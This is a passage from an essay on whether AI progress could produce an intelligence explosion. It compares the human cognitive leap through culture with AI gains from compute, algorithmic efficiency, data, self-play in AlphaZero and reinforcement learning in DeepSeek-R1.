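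The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008, estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when everyone foraged, about every 1,000 years once most people farmed, and about every 15 years in the industrial age. The foraging figure is a guess based on population, but even if it were far off, industrial growth would still be thousands of times faster than growth under foraging. Human brains had reached roughly their present size long before farming began, so growth sped up without much change in brain size.

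Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) conclude from such evidence in *What Makes Us Smart?* that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations, not "from our innate brainpower or raw computational capacities". This is hard to dispute for the period since farming began, but less convincing for the preceding few million years, when brains and culture changed together.

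A simple calculation shows how the two can depend on each other. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill survives on average for

1 / (1 − p) generations

Knowledge passed on with 90% accuracy lasts 10 generations, at 95% it lasts 20, and at 99% it lasts 100. A slightly better brain can therefore preserve much more knowledge. More knowledge gives a good learner more to gain, which favours better brains. According to Econlib's *The Social Learning Animal*, the biologist Kevin Laland attributes the near-quadrupling of hominid brains to this kind of feedback.

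Orangutans provide a little evidence that opportunities to learn from others also select for better individual problem-solving. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two closely related species living in zoos under similar conditions. The Sumatran species, which is more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the Bornean one, though a comparison of two species can't rule out other causes.

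### Tests on apes, brains and schoolchildren

Psychologists have tried to measure the contributions of brains and upbringing separately. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same battery of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. It had 16 tasks, and *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes the ape sample as the largest in comparative psychology up to then. The physical tasks included finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a tool. In the social ones, the child or ape had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze or understand a gesture. These are the shares of trials they got right:

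| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

What *The lemur baseline* calls the general intelligence hypothesis holds that larger brains help by providing faster learning and more memory. If so, the children should have done better in both groups of tasks. Children of that age already have brains more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, but they had no advantage on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from others, which give them access to the rest of their culture's knowledge.

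The study can't separate the effects of hardware from those of training. The children had spent two and a half years among people who talked to them, and the chimpanzees, at an average age of ten, had had four times as long to learn about objects. The experimenters were human, which probably helped the children in the social tasks. The children were also at the very start of their education, and a few years later they would have done far better than the chimpanzees on physical problems as well.

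The battery may be too coarse to detect what a large brain adds. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable to those of apes, although a long-tailed macaque's brain is only about a sixth the size of a chimpanzee's. Ravens, whose brains weigh some 15 grams, can do about as well, as the title of *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* indicates.

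Within our own species, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Studies with striking results are more likely to be published, which may have raised the figure. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by registering their analysis in advance. They used brain scans and reasoning tests from 13,608 British adults, accounted for age, sex, height, social background and ancestry, and found a correlation of 0.19.

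Brain volume accounts for only 4 to 6% of the variance in scores (the square of the correlation). The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average, or roughly a tenth larger, would score about three points higher on average (0.19 × 15 ≈ 2.9, or 3.6 with the higher correlation).

Part of that small difference may have other causes, such as childhood nutrition. Volume is also a crude measure of hardware because it leaves out how a brain is wired. The studies show that a slightly larger human brain doesn't make someone a genius, but they have no bearing on a brain twice the normal size, since nobody in the samples had one.

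The evidence that schooling raises scores is better, because accidents of policy come close to a real experiment. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets with over 600,000 participants, using three kinds of study:

- Some compared people who had had similar scores earlier but then spent different lengths of time in school. Each extra year added about 1.2 IQ points.
- Others used reforms that made children stay in school longer, and found about 2.1 points a year.
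- The rest compared children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school, who were almost the same age but differed by a year of teaching. They found about 5.2 points.

The overall average was 3.4 points a year. This is good evidence that training can raise the performance of the same hardware, although pupils may partly be learning the kind of task used in IQ tests. It isn't clear that the gains add up over many years.

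Nearly everyone in these studies had a normal human brain, a language and several years of education, so the studies measure only the effect of a slightly bigger brain or slightly more schooling. They don't establish that a year of school is generally worth about as much as a tenth more brain, and they can't show what a person would be like without a normal brain, a language or an education.

### What evolution was selecting for

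Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the human leap is weak evidence about AI, because evolution wasn't selecting for it. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on doing science or building on other animals' discoveries. Evolution also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, but that evolution didn't select. Once those abilities became advantageous, they improved quickly. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects AI's usefulness to grow more smoothly.

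He still expected fast progress. He thought the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year, and even the four-year doubling would be several times faster than any growth in history. He claimed only that AI systems somewhat short of human ability would already be changing the world, which chimpanzees never did.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in writing. Yudkowsky accepted that development aimed at general ability should follow a somewhat different curve. But he pointed out that selection adds only a few genes at a time, and that humans gained an enormous range of abilities over a short period. He concluded that some small changes to a mind's design must have very large effects, whatever evolution was selecting for. This is a reasonable inference about brains like a chimpanzee's, but it doesn't show that AI developers will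 come across such a change late and all at once.

If compute keeps growing while AI researchers miss an important idea, much as evolution went a long time without producing advanced culture, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone finally finds it. Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. He also doubts that anyone watching chimpanzees would have predicted how much they could gain from culture.

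Ngo also asked why other animals have no advanced culture. He gave a 45% probability to Christiano's explanation that evolution wasn't selecting for it, 40% to culture being of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human, and 15% to the necessary skills being too complex for animals below that level to evolve. He called these numbers very rough. If culture becomes useful only near the human level, the human leap came from the nature of intelligence itself, and AI could make a similar leap even if developers aim for usefulness all along.

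Christiano's reply also weakens the argument from culture. People with modern brains took tens of thousands of years to develop writing and science, but they lived in small groups, died young and were not trying to build a civilisation. The pace of their progress is therefore no better a guide to how fast machines will progress than the pace at which their brains evolved.

### Whether machines could repeat the leap

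Some gains are possible only once. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, gives the example of biology, where no later refinement can match the step from having no theory of evolution to understanding natural selection. He cites Hanson as making essentially the same point. If the largest human advantage over chimpanzees is the ability to form and share concepts at all, a machine can't gain the same advantage over people, who already have it.

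Yudkowsky considered a version of this objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He accepted that hominids had crossed important thresholds, but doubted that such a young species was already "99% over" any of them. People share knowledge slowly, through speech and reading, whereas AI systems could copy whole skills. He also observed that the printing press brought larger gains than speech or writing seemed to, which is odd if the first ability to share knowledge was what mattered. But he acknowledged that going from no sharing to a little might bring most of the benefit, and doubted that growth records alone could settle the question. Hanson's estimates do suggest that better ways of using and sharing knowledge kept bringing gains long after language appeared, and Hanson thinks machine intelligence could start an era in which the economy doubles within months or even weeks.

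Language models also differ from early humans in having a large body of culture to learn from at the start. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* emphasises that they depend on human culture that the internet has made available in machine-readable form. Hominids became able to absorb culture when there was hardly any to absorb, and then took thousands of generations to build it up. A model absorbs much of that culture in its first training run, so it can't get the same gain by training on it again.

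Quintin Pope makes a related argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. He attributes the human take-off to causes specific to evolution. Genes don't carry what a brain has learned, so before culture almost everything an animal learned died with it. AI developers, by contrast, can keep a model's parameters and training data, and copies of a model can pool what they learn. A reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, agrees that machines don't have this problem, but argues that the role of culture in the human take-off is too poorly understood to support firm conclusions about AI. Human history still shows that people with the same brains can become vastly more capable as they accumulate knowledge. But we can't infer from it how fast machines could add to that knowledge, because people communicated slowly and had to teach every generation from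 the beginning.

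## How much of AI progress came from compute

Brains and culture grew together for most of human prehistory, and nobody can rerun that history with one held fixed. AI's history is shorter and better documented. Researchers have often published the compute they used along with their results, and engineers can still run old programs on new computers. This evidence gives some idea of how much a given increase in compute has improved capability, and how much of the improvement came from better methods.

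### What ten times the computing power bought

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares results from five fields, some going back to the 1950s, with the computing power used to produce each one. The table covers all the fields except BP's search for oil.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power | Data points |
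|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |

US government forecasters steadily cut the error in three-day temperature forecasts from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. At the rate in the table, each further degree of improvement would take about 1,000 times as much computing power.

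The percentages are less reliable than the gains, because the fit attributes to computing power everything that improved alongside it, including the programs. In chess, this leaves only 12% for better methods and all other causes. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a study in which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do that three years later, so better methods must have contributed well over 12%. The protein result is based on five systems, including AlphaFold 2, whose designers changed the method as well as the amount of computing.

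Thompson and colleagues base their argument that computing power causes the gains on engineers' own tests. For example, forecasters can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and check whether the forecast improves. Such tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't measure how much of fifty years of progress came from it.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses these findings to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He says that exponential growth in computing has brought linear gains at best on almost any measure, so even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing to grow faster than exponentially. He notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He invites his opponents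 to name a plausible measure that does grow exponentially.

The argument depends heavily on the choice of units. Elo ratings are already logarithmic, because a player who is ahead by d points can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points. A lead of 242 gives 80%, or odds of four to one. So the same chess results could also be reported as a fourfold gain in the odds of winning for each tenfold increase in computing power, and by that measure chess programs improved exponentially.

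METR's time horizon, which appeared a year after Thorstad's paper, answers his challenge more directly because it is measured in hours of work and has grown exponentially. But part of his argument still holds. The curve fitted in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) implies that ten times the training compute, with the same methods, makes the horizon only about 2.8 times as long. Capability therefore grows less than in proportion to compute even on a measure that suits Thorstad's opponents, so an intelligence explosion would have to get much of its speed from better methods.

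### Dividing the credit between compute and methods

The cleanest way to separate the effects of hardware and methods is to pair old versions of each with new versions of the other. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Researchers ran solvers from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so in this field twenty years of better methods helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

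Nobody has done this for the largest language models, because it would mean spending a modern training budget on the methods of 2012. Ho and colleagues used statistics instead. They gathered results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and started from the Chinchilla formula, with N parameters and D tokens. They then let each parameter and each token count for more as the years went by:

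effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = D × e^(b × years)

If a model from 2020 predicts text better than a model of the same size trained on the same amount of data would have in 2015, a and b account for the difference in the fit. The best fit implied that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of nearly three each year.

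At that rate, better methods over the nine years from 2014 were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. The compute that developers actually used grew about a million-fold in the same period. Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement in prediction between particular pairs of models. Because the factors interact, each one's share depends on the order in which you add them, so the researchers averaged over all possible orders. They attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement to scale and 5 to 40% to better methods. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, larger models account for 49%, more training data for 32%, and better methods for 19%. Between an early 2018 transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) and GPT-3, better methods account for only 7%.

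These shares don't quite separate compute from everything else. The share for scale includes the gain from having more text, which faster chips alone would not have provided. The share for algorithms includes the gain from better text, because the fit can't distinguish improvements in the text from improvements in how well networks learn from it. Ho and colleagues got the 22,000-fold figure by compounding a yearly rate, and they warn that no pair of models in their data shows a gain anywhere near that large.

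### Methods that pay off only at scale

If better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to identify them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, predicted a total gain of 21.7 times. When the researchers made all the changes together, they measured a gain of 7.9 times. Adding published estimates for other innovations, including better datasets, still gave a total of less than 100 times.

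Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by varying the scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The gap widens because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. They extended the two curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and attributed a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The change from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both produce larger gains at larger scales.

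As a result, it is hard to separate the contribution of compute from that of methods. All the new methods together might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 20 at 10^16 FLOP, but they reduce it by a factor of 3,360 at 2023 budgets. Someone who imagines the methods improving before compute grew will therefore credit them with a factor of 20, while someone who imagines compute growing first will credit them with 3,360.

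The yearly rate of progress also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that all use the same efficient design and differ only in having more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, even though the design never changes. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

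The experiments were small, with no model above 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the 22,000-fold estimate, points out that they require extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues themselves note that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled differently. But the main idea doesn't depend on the exact figures. If much of the measured progress in algorithms came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scales, that progress would slow down when compute stopped growing, even if researchers were as inventive as before.

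### From 3 to 60 times a year

*The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by 3 to 60 times a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times. At 3 times a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP in five years. At 60 times a year, it would take about 10^17 FLOP, which an ordinary graphics card can do within an hour.

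The highest figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). He measured how quickly the least compute any developer needed to reach a given benchmark score fell between 2023 and 2025. One average of the results was 57 times per year, which he rounds to 60, and the median was 16. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead fits a statistical model to many benchmarks at once.

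| Source | Central estimate per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | not given | gains rebuilt from small experiments, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64, with updated data | pretraining, by text prediction |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 2 to 40 | training compute and time horizons |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2 to 50 | benchmark scores |
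| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | the author's best guess for all training |
| Scher | 20 | 2 to 200 | his best guess for catching up |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher's figures describe catching up, where a developer reproduces a capability that another developer has already reached. The newcomer knows that it can be done and may be able to train on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate, with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. A developer at the frontier has no better model to copy, so the figure of 60 times a year is a poor guide to how fast new methods could advance the frontier on fixed compute.

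Estimates also change with the level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every three weeks. Those are efficiency gains of about 3 times and 250,000 times a year. Scher's results range from 2 times a year at one benchmark score to 30,000 times at another. There are only a few models at each level, so a single pair can change an estimate enormously. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times a year.

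The slower estimates may be biased too. Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower their estimate of progress by a factor of about ten. The bias could also run the other way, because most of the slower estimates leave out much of the progress in training after pretraining. Few developers publish how much compute they spend on that training.

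A different kind of evidence, the falling price of running a model that reaches a fixed score, supports a figure near the lower end. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a gain of about 3 times a year, close to the rate for pretraining. A gain of "several times a year" is well supported, but the exact rate is too uncertain for a precise forecast.

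### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to time horizons if developers could no longer increase compute so quickly. Their model has two parts. In the first, the horizon depends on effective compute, so

growth of horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where growth is measured on a logarithmic scale and s is about 0.45. In the second, algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments. New ideas get harder to find, so steady improvement requires steady exponential growth in experiment compute. Both parts then depend on compute, and if its growth rate halves, the growth rate of the horizon eventually halves as well.

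Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold. Effective compute then grows 14-fold a year and the horizon grows by a factor of 14^0.45, or about 3.3, so the horizon doubles every seven months. This matches the trend from 2019 to 2025, but it isn't an independent check, because Whitfill and colleagues derived the 3.5 figure from that trend.

If compute stopped growing but methods kept improving at the old rate, the horizon would still double about every 15 months. In the researchers' model, however, methods improve more and more slowly without additional experiment compute, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

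The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. A time horizon of one month at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast that experiment compute is the only limit on new methods, and they acknowledge that this rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still reduced the horizon's growth by about 45%, but they didn't model AI systems that could multiply the research workforce. They tested only the first part of the model experimentally, by comparing different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen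 2.5. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, although the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models.

Progress since then has also been faster than their steady trend. In METR's later results, the doubling time is nearer to four months than seven, and Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute. Either developers greatly increased their spending on experiments or something other than compute sped up. The model is a reasonable warning that a chip shortage could slow progress, but it is weak evidence that nothing else could make up for the shortage.

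### GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was clearly the stronger model, yet Epoch AI estimates that it took less compute to train. A simple reading of the hardware forecasts implies that the model trained with more compute should have been stronger.

A change in method can explain it. GPT-5 was trained to reason at length before it answers, largely through reinforcement learning, and GPT-4.5 was not. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5 used a third of GPT-4.5's training compute. A tenfold gain would still give it more than three times as much effective compute as GPT-4.5. Some of this saving is offset later, since a model that reasons at length needs more inference compute for each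 answer.

GPT-5 may also have benefited from compute used to train other models. An author at Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, learned partly from GPT-4.5's output. If GPT-5 also learned from that output, GPT-4.5's larger training run helped to produce it. The comparison with GPT-4.5 is good evidence that the size of one training run doesn't determine capability, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have built GPT-5 with less compute overall.

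Extra compute may explain the jump in capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Mythos made about six months' worth of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. It considers several explanations, including chance, AI systems that speed up research, and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger.

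Under the usual rule for pretraining, a model five times larger needs five times the compute if it is trained on the same amount of text, and 25 times if the text grows in proportion. No company could repeat such an increase every two months, so the jump would have brought later progress forward. Todd thinks this explanation and chance are the most plausible.

The price is weak evidence, because Anthropic can charge more for a model that customers want more. Outside estimates also put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch AI's version of the index. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, and even rough public estimates are hard to find for the frontier models of 2026, so the most recent progress is the hardest to explain.

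### Whether better data did most of the work

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that models have improved mainly because developers trained them on more and better data, and used compute to produce it. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example.

Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making data. A model attempts the same task hundreds or thousands of times, and its successes become the training material. This only works if the model sometimes succeeds, so developers first pay experts to write examples. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. He says the companies supplying this material earn billions of dollars a year.

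Patel's main evidence is that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can copy a leading model's data by asking it questions through its public interface and training on the answers, but it can't copy the training settings and design tricks this way. Patel argues that catching up would take longer if those tricks were the main source of progress.

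The short lag fits his explanation, but it fits others too. Researchers publish methods, change employers and sometimes find the same trick independently, and a capability is easier to reach once people know it is possible. Even if progress were only 3 times a year, a follower would need about 30% less compute after four months. At Scher's median of 16 times a year, it would need 60% less, although that figure already includes distillation. A follower can also tune its model to the benchmarks used to measure the lag, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is.

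Data certainly explains some of the gain. Ho and colleagues attributed far more of the improvement in efficiency to better use of data than to better use of parameters (17% against 2% of total progress between a 2012 network and GPT-3), though small changes to the fit alter that split. It is less clear that data explains most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues note that models learn from most older web datasets with efficiencies that differ by less than a factor of three, while the creators of one newer dataset claim a factor of ten. One Epoch AI writer, who leans towards data as an important cause, says that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

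Some evidence also goes against Patel's doubts about learning itself. Ho and colleagues cite research on video games and simulated robots in which the experience needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months. That research dates from 2021, and results from games may not apply to language models, but it shows that sample efficiency can improve quickly when researchers work on it.

### Compute that buys methods and data

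Suppose a developer gets ten times as many chips. She makes her final training run three times larger. She uses the remaining compute to run experiments, which lead to a method twice as efficient, and to generate practice material, which raises efficiency by another factor of 1.5. She would have made none of these three gains without the new chips. But an outside observer would see three times the training compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, and would attribute half the progress to each.

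Full-scale experiments need a lot of compute but are hard to avoid. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Generated data also depends on compute. A thousand attempts at a programming problem use a thousand times the inference compute of one, and the successful attempts are then counted as data in accounts of AI progress.

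Giving compute all the credit would be just as misleading. Another developer with the same chips might choose worse experiments and learn nothing useful from them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth of about 140% a year in the staff of AI laboratories since ChatGPT appeared, so the number of people available to choose experiments grew quickly too. When chips, researchers, data and spending all rise together, a statistical fit can't reliably show what would have happened if only one of them had risen.

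The period from 1960 to 1990 is the closest thing to a historical test of whether AI can progress without faster computers. By Moravec's account, AI researchers kept using machines of about the same speed during those years and made little progress. They also had little data and few colleagues. A laboratory that stopped buying chips today would still have trillions of times more processing power than those researchers had, and could use all of it to look for better methods.

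## Using compute to generate experience

The supply of human text is limited, but a computer can also produce material to learn from by practising. It can play games against itself, attempt mathematics problems, or write programs and run them to see whether they work. Where such practice is possible, more compute means more experience, so the objection that a fast machine still has to learn is much weaker. Machines need the extra experience because they learn far less from each example than people do.

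### How much more data machines need

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If each token counts as a word, a model trained on 50 trillion tokens has processed 250,000 times as many words as a person has by adulthood.

People also learn through their senses. Patel estimates that everything a person sees, hears and feels before adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the ratio falls from 250,000 to 500. He doubts that this extra information makes people intelligent, because blind and deaf people miss a lot of it and are still intelligent. But they still learn through their other senses, as Helen Keller did.

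Another objection is that a child's brain has hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind it. Like Kurzweil, Patel replies that the genome is far too small to contain a trained brain. It holds at most 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution instead found a good method of learning. That seems right, but it concedes much of the objection, because even a short method can take an enormous search to find. Evolution also doesn't explain why models remain slow learners after pretraining. An educated person can pick up a new programming language without a hundred teachers, but Patel says a pretrained model needs roughly that many.

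Making models larger wouldn't come close to closing a 250,000-fold gap, or even a 500-fold one. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, while Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models do learn more from each token, but by the corrected Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large one would need about a seventh of Chinchilla's text to match it.

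Poor sample efficiency is a serious problem only where examples are scarce. Nobody would pay to train a programmer who had to read every public program on the internet before she could write one. But a company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions with customers.

### Training on a child's share of words

Researchers have also tested how much a language model can learn from as few words as a child hears. Since 2023 the BabyLM competition has invited them to train models on 100 million words or fewer. The organisers supply a collection that includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopaedia articles. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the latest completed round, which received 32 models.

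The models did best on grammar. In one test, a model gets two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and passes if it gives that one the higher probability. Some BabyLM models did about as well on this as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta trained on trillions of tokens. The BabyLM models did worse on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, and fell short of both Llama and people. Another study at the same workshop tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children.

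The models also lacked in-context learning. The organisers wanted to use simple prompts in place of some tests that require extra training, but found that models trained on so little data couldn't reliably use them. They cite research in which the parts of a network that enable in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A large model can learn quickly from a few examples during a session, but so far it gets that ability from training on more text than any child could take in.

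BabyLM also gives some evidence on how far compute can replace data. In 2024, teams that trained on the text more times got better results, so in 2025 the organisers allowed only ten passes to keep the contest fair. Under this limit, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relation between compute and scores in the text-only tracks. Changes to the network's design or to the training objective helped most. Still, the best new model in the 100-million-word track averaged 39.0, below the 43.5 of a version of the previous year's winner.

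*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round of BabyLM, with a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models built to its rules that learn how to split words into tokens. One of them scored 78.2% on the grammar test, compared with 74.7% for the same kind of network with ordinary tokens. Its average over all six tests hardly changed, though a second model gained about four points. These are useful improvements, but a method that learned as efficiently as a child would produce much larger ones.

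### How AlphaZero taught itself chess

For some tasks, a developer can leave sample efficiency as it is and generate more examples. The clearest case is AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned:

1. A neural network starts with random parameters. For any position, it produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
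2. Before each move, the program explores 800 possible continuations. It prefers moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has explored little so far.
3. It then chooses a move, with a higher chance for those it explored more often, and does the same for the other side until the game ends.
4. The rules of chess determine who has won.
5. The training program adjusts the network's parameters. Its estimates move closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities move closer to the choices made after exploring.
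6. The next games use the adjusted network, so the exploration starts from better guesses.

Exploration usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training the network to make that move without exploring first turns the compute used for exploration into lasting skill. The improved network then explores more intelligently, and the process repeats.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. After four hours it was already stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs, and after the full nine hours it played a 100-game match against Stockfish without losing once. Someone who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 220,000, so AlphaZero needed some 200 lifetimes of practice. It learned very inefficiently by human standards, but this hardly mattered because DeepMind could generate games so quickly. It used 5,000 chips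 to play the games and only 64 to adjust the network. The extra chips gave AlphaZero in nine hours the experience that a single chip would have taken about five years to generate.

Self-play on this scale was possible because chess, like Go, has three convenient properties:

- *Exact rules.* The practice games were real chess and not an approximation.
- *Free restarts.* It could begin a new game at any time and play thousands at once, at no cost except compute.
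- *A certain score.* The program could tell the result of every game without asking anyone.

Playing against itself also gave AlphaZero an opponent that was always about as good as it was. Most tasks have no opponent, so someone has to find problems of suitable difficulty.

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming resemble chess in that a program can check each attempt, by comparing an answer with the known one or running code on test cases, and a model can attempt the same problem as often as its developer likes. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, starting from an ordinary pretrained language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company gave the model no human solutions to imitate, because these might have stopped it from finding better methods.

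For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. The training program rewarded correct answers and also a required layout. It then compared the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantages. If the attempts are all correct or all wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about getting the answer right.

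Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question several times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. Its attempts grew longer during training, and it began to check its own steps and try alternatives, although nobody had shown it how.

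This stage took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), only 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). Developers have since put much more compute into this stage.

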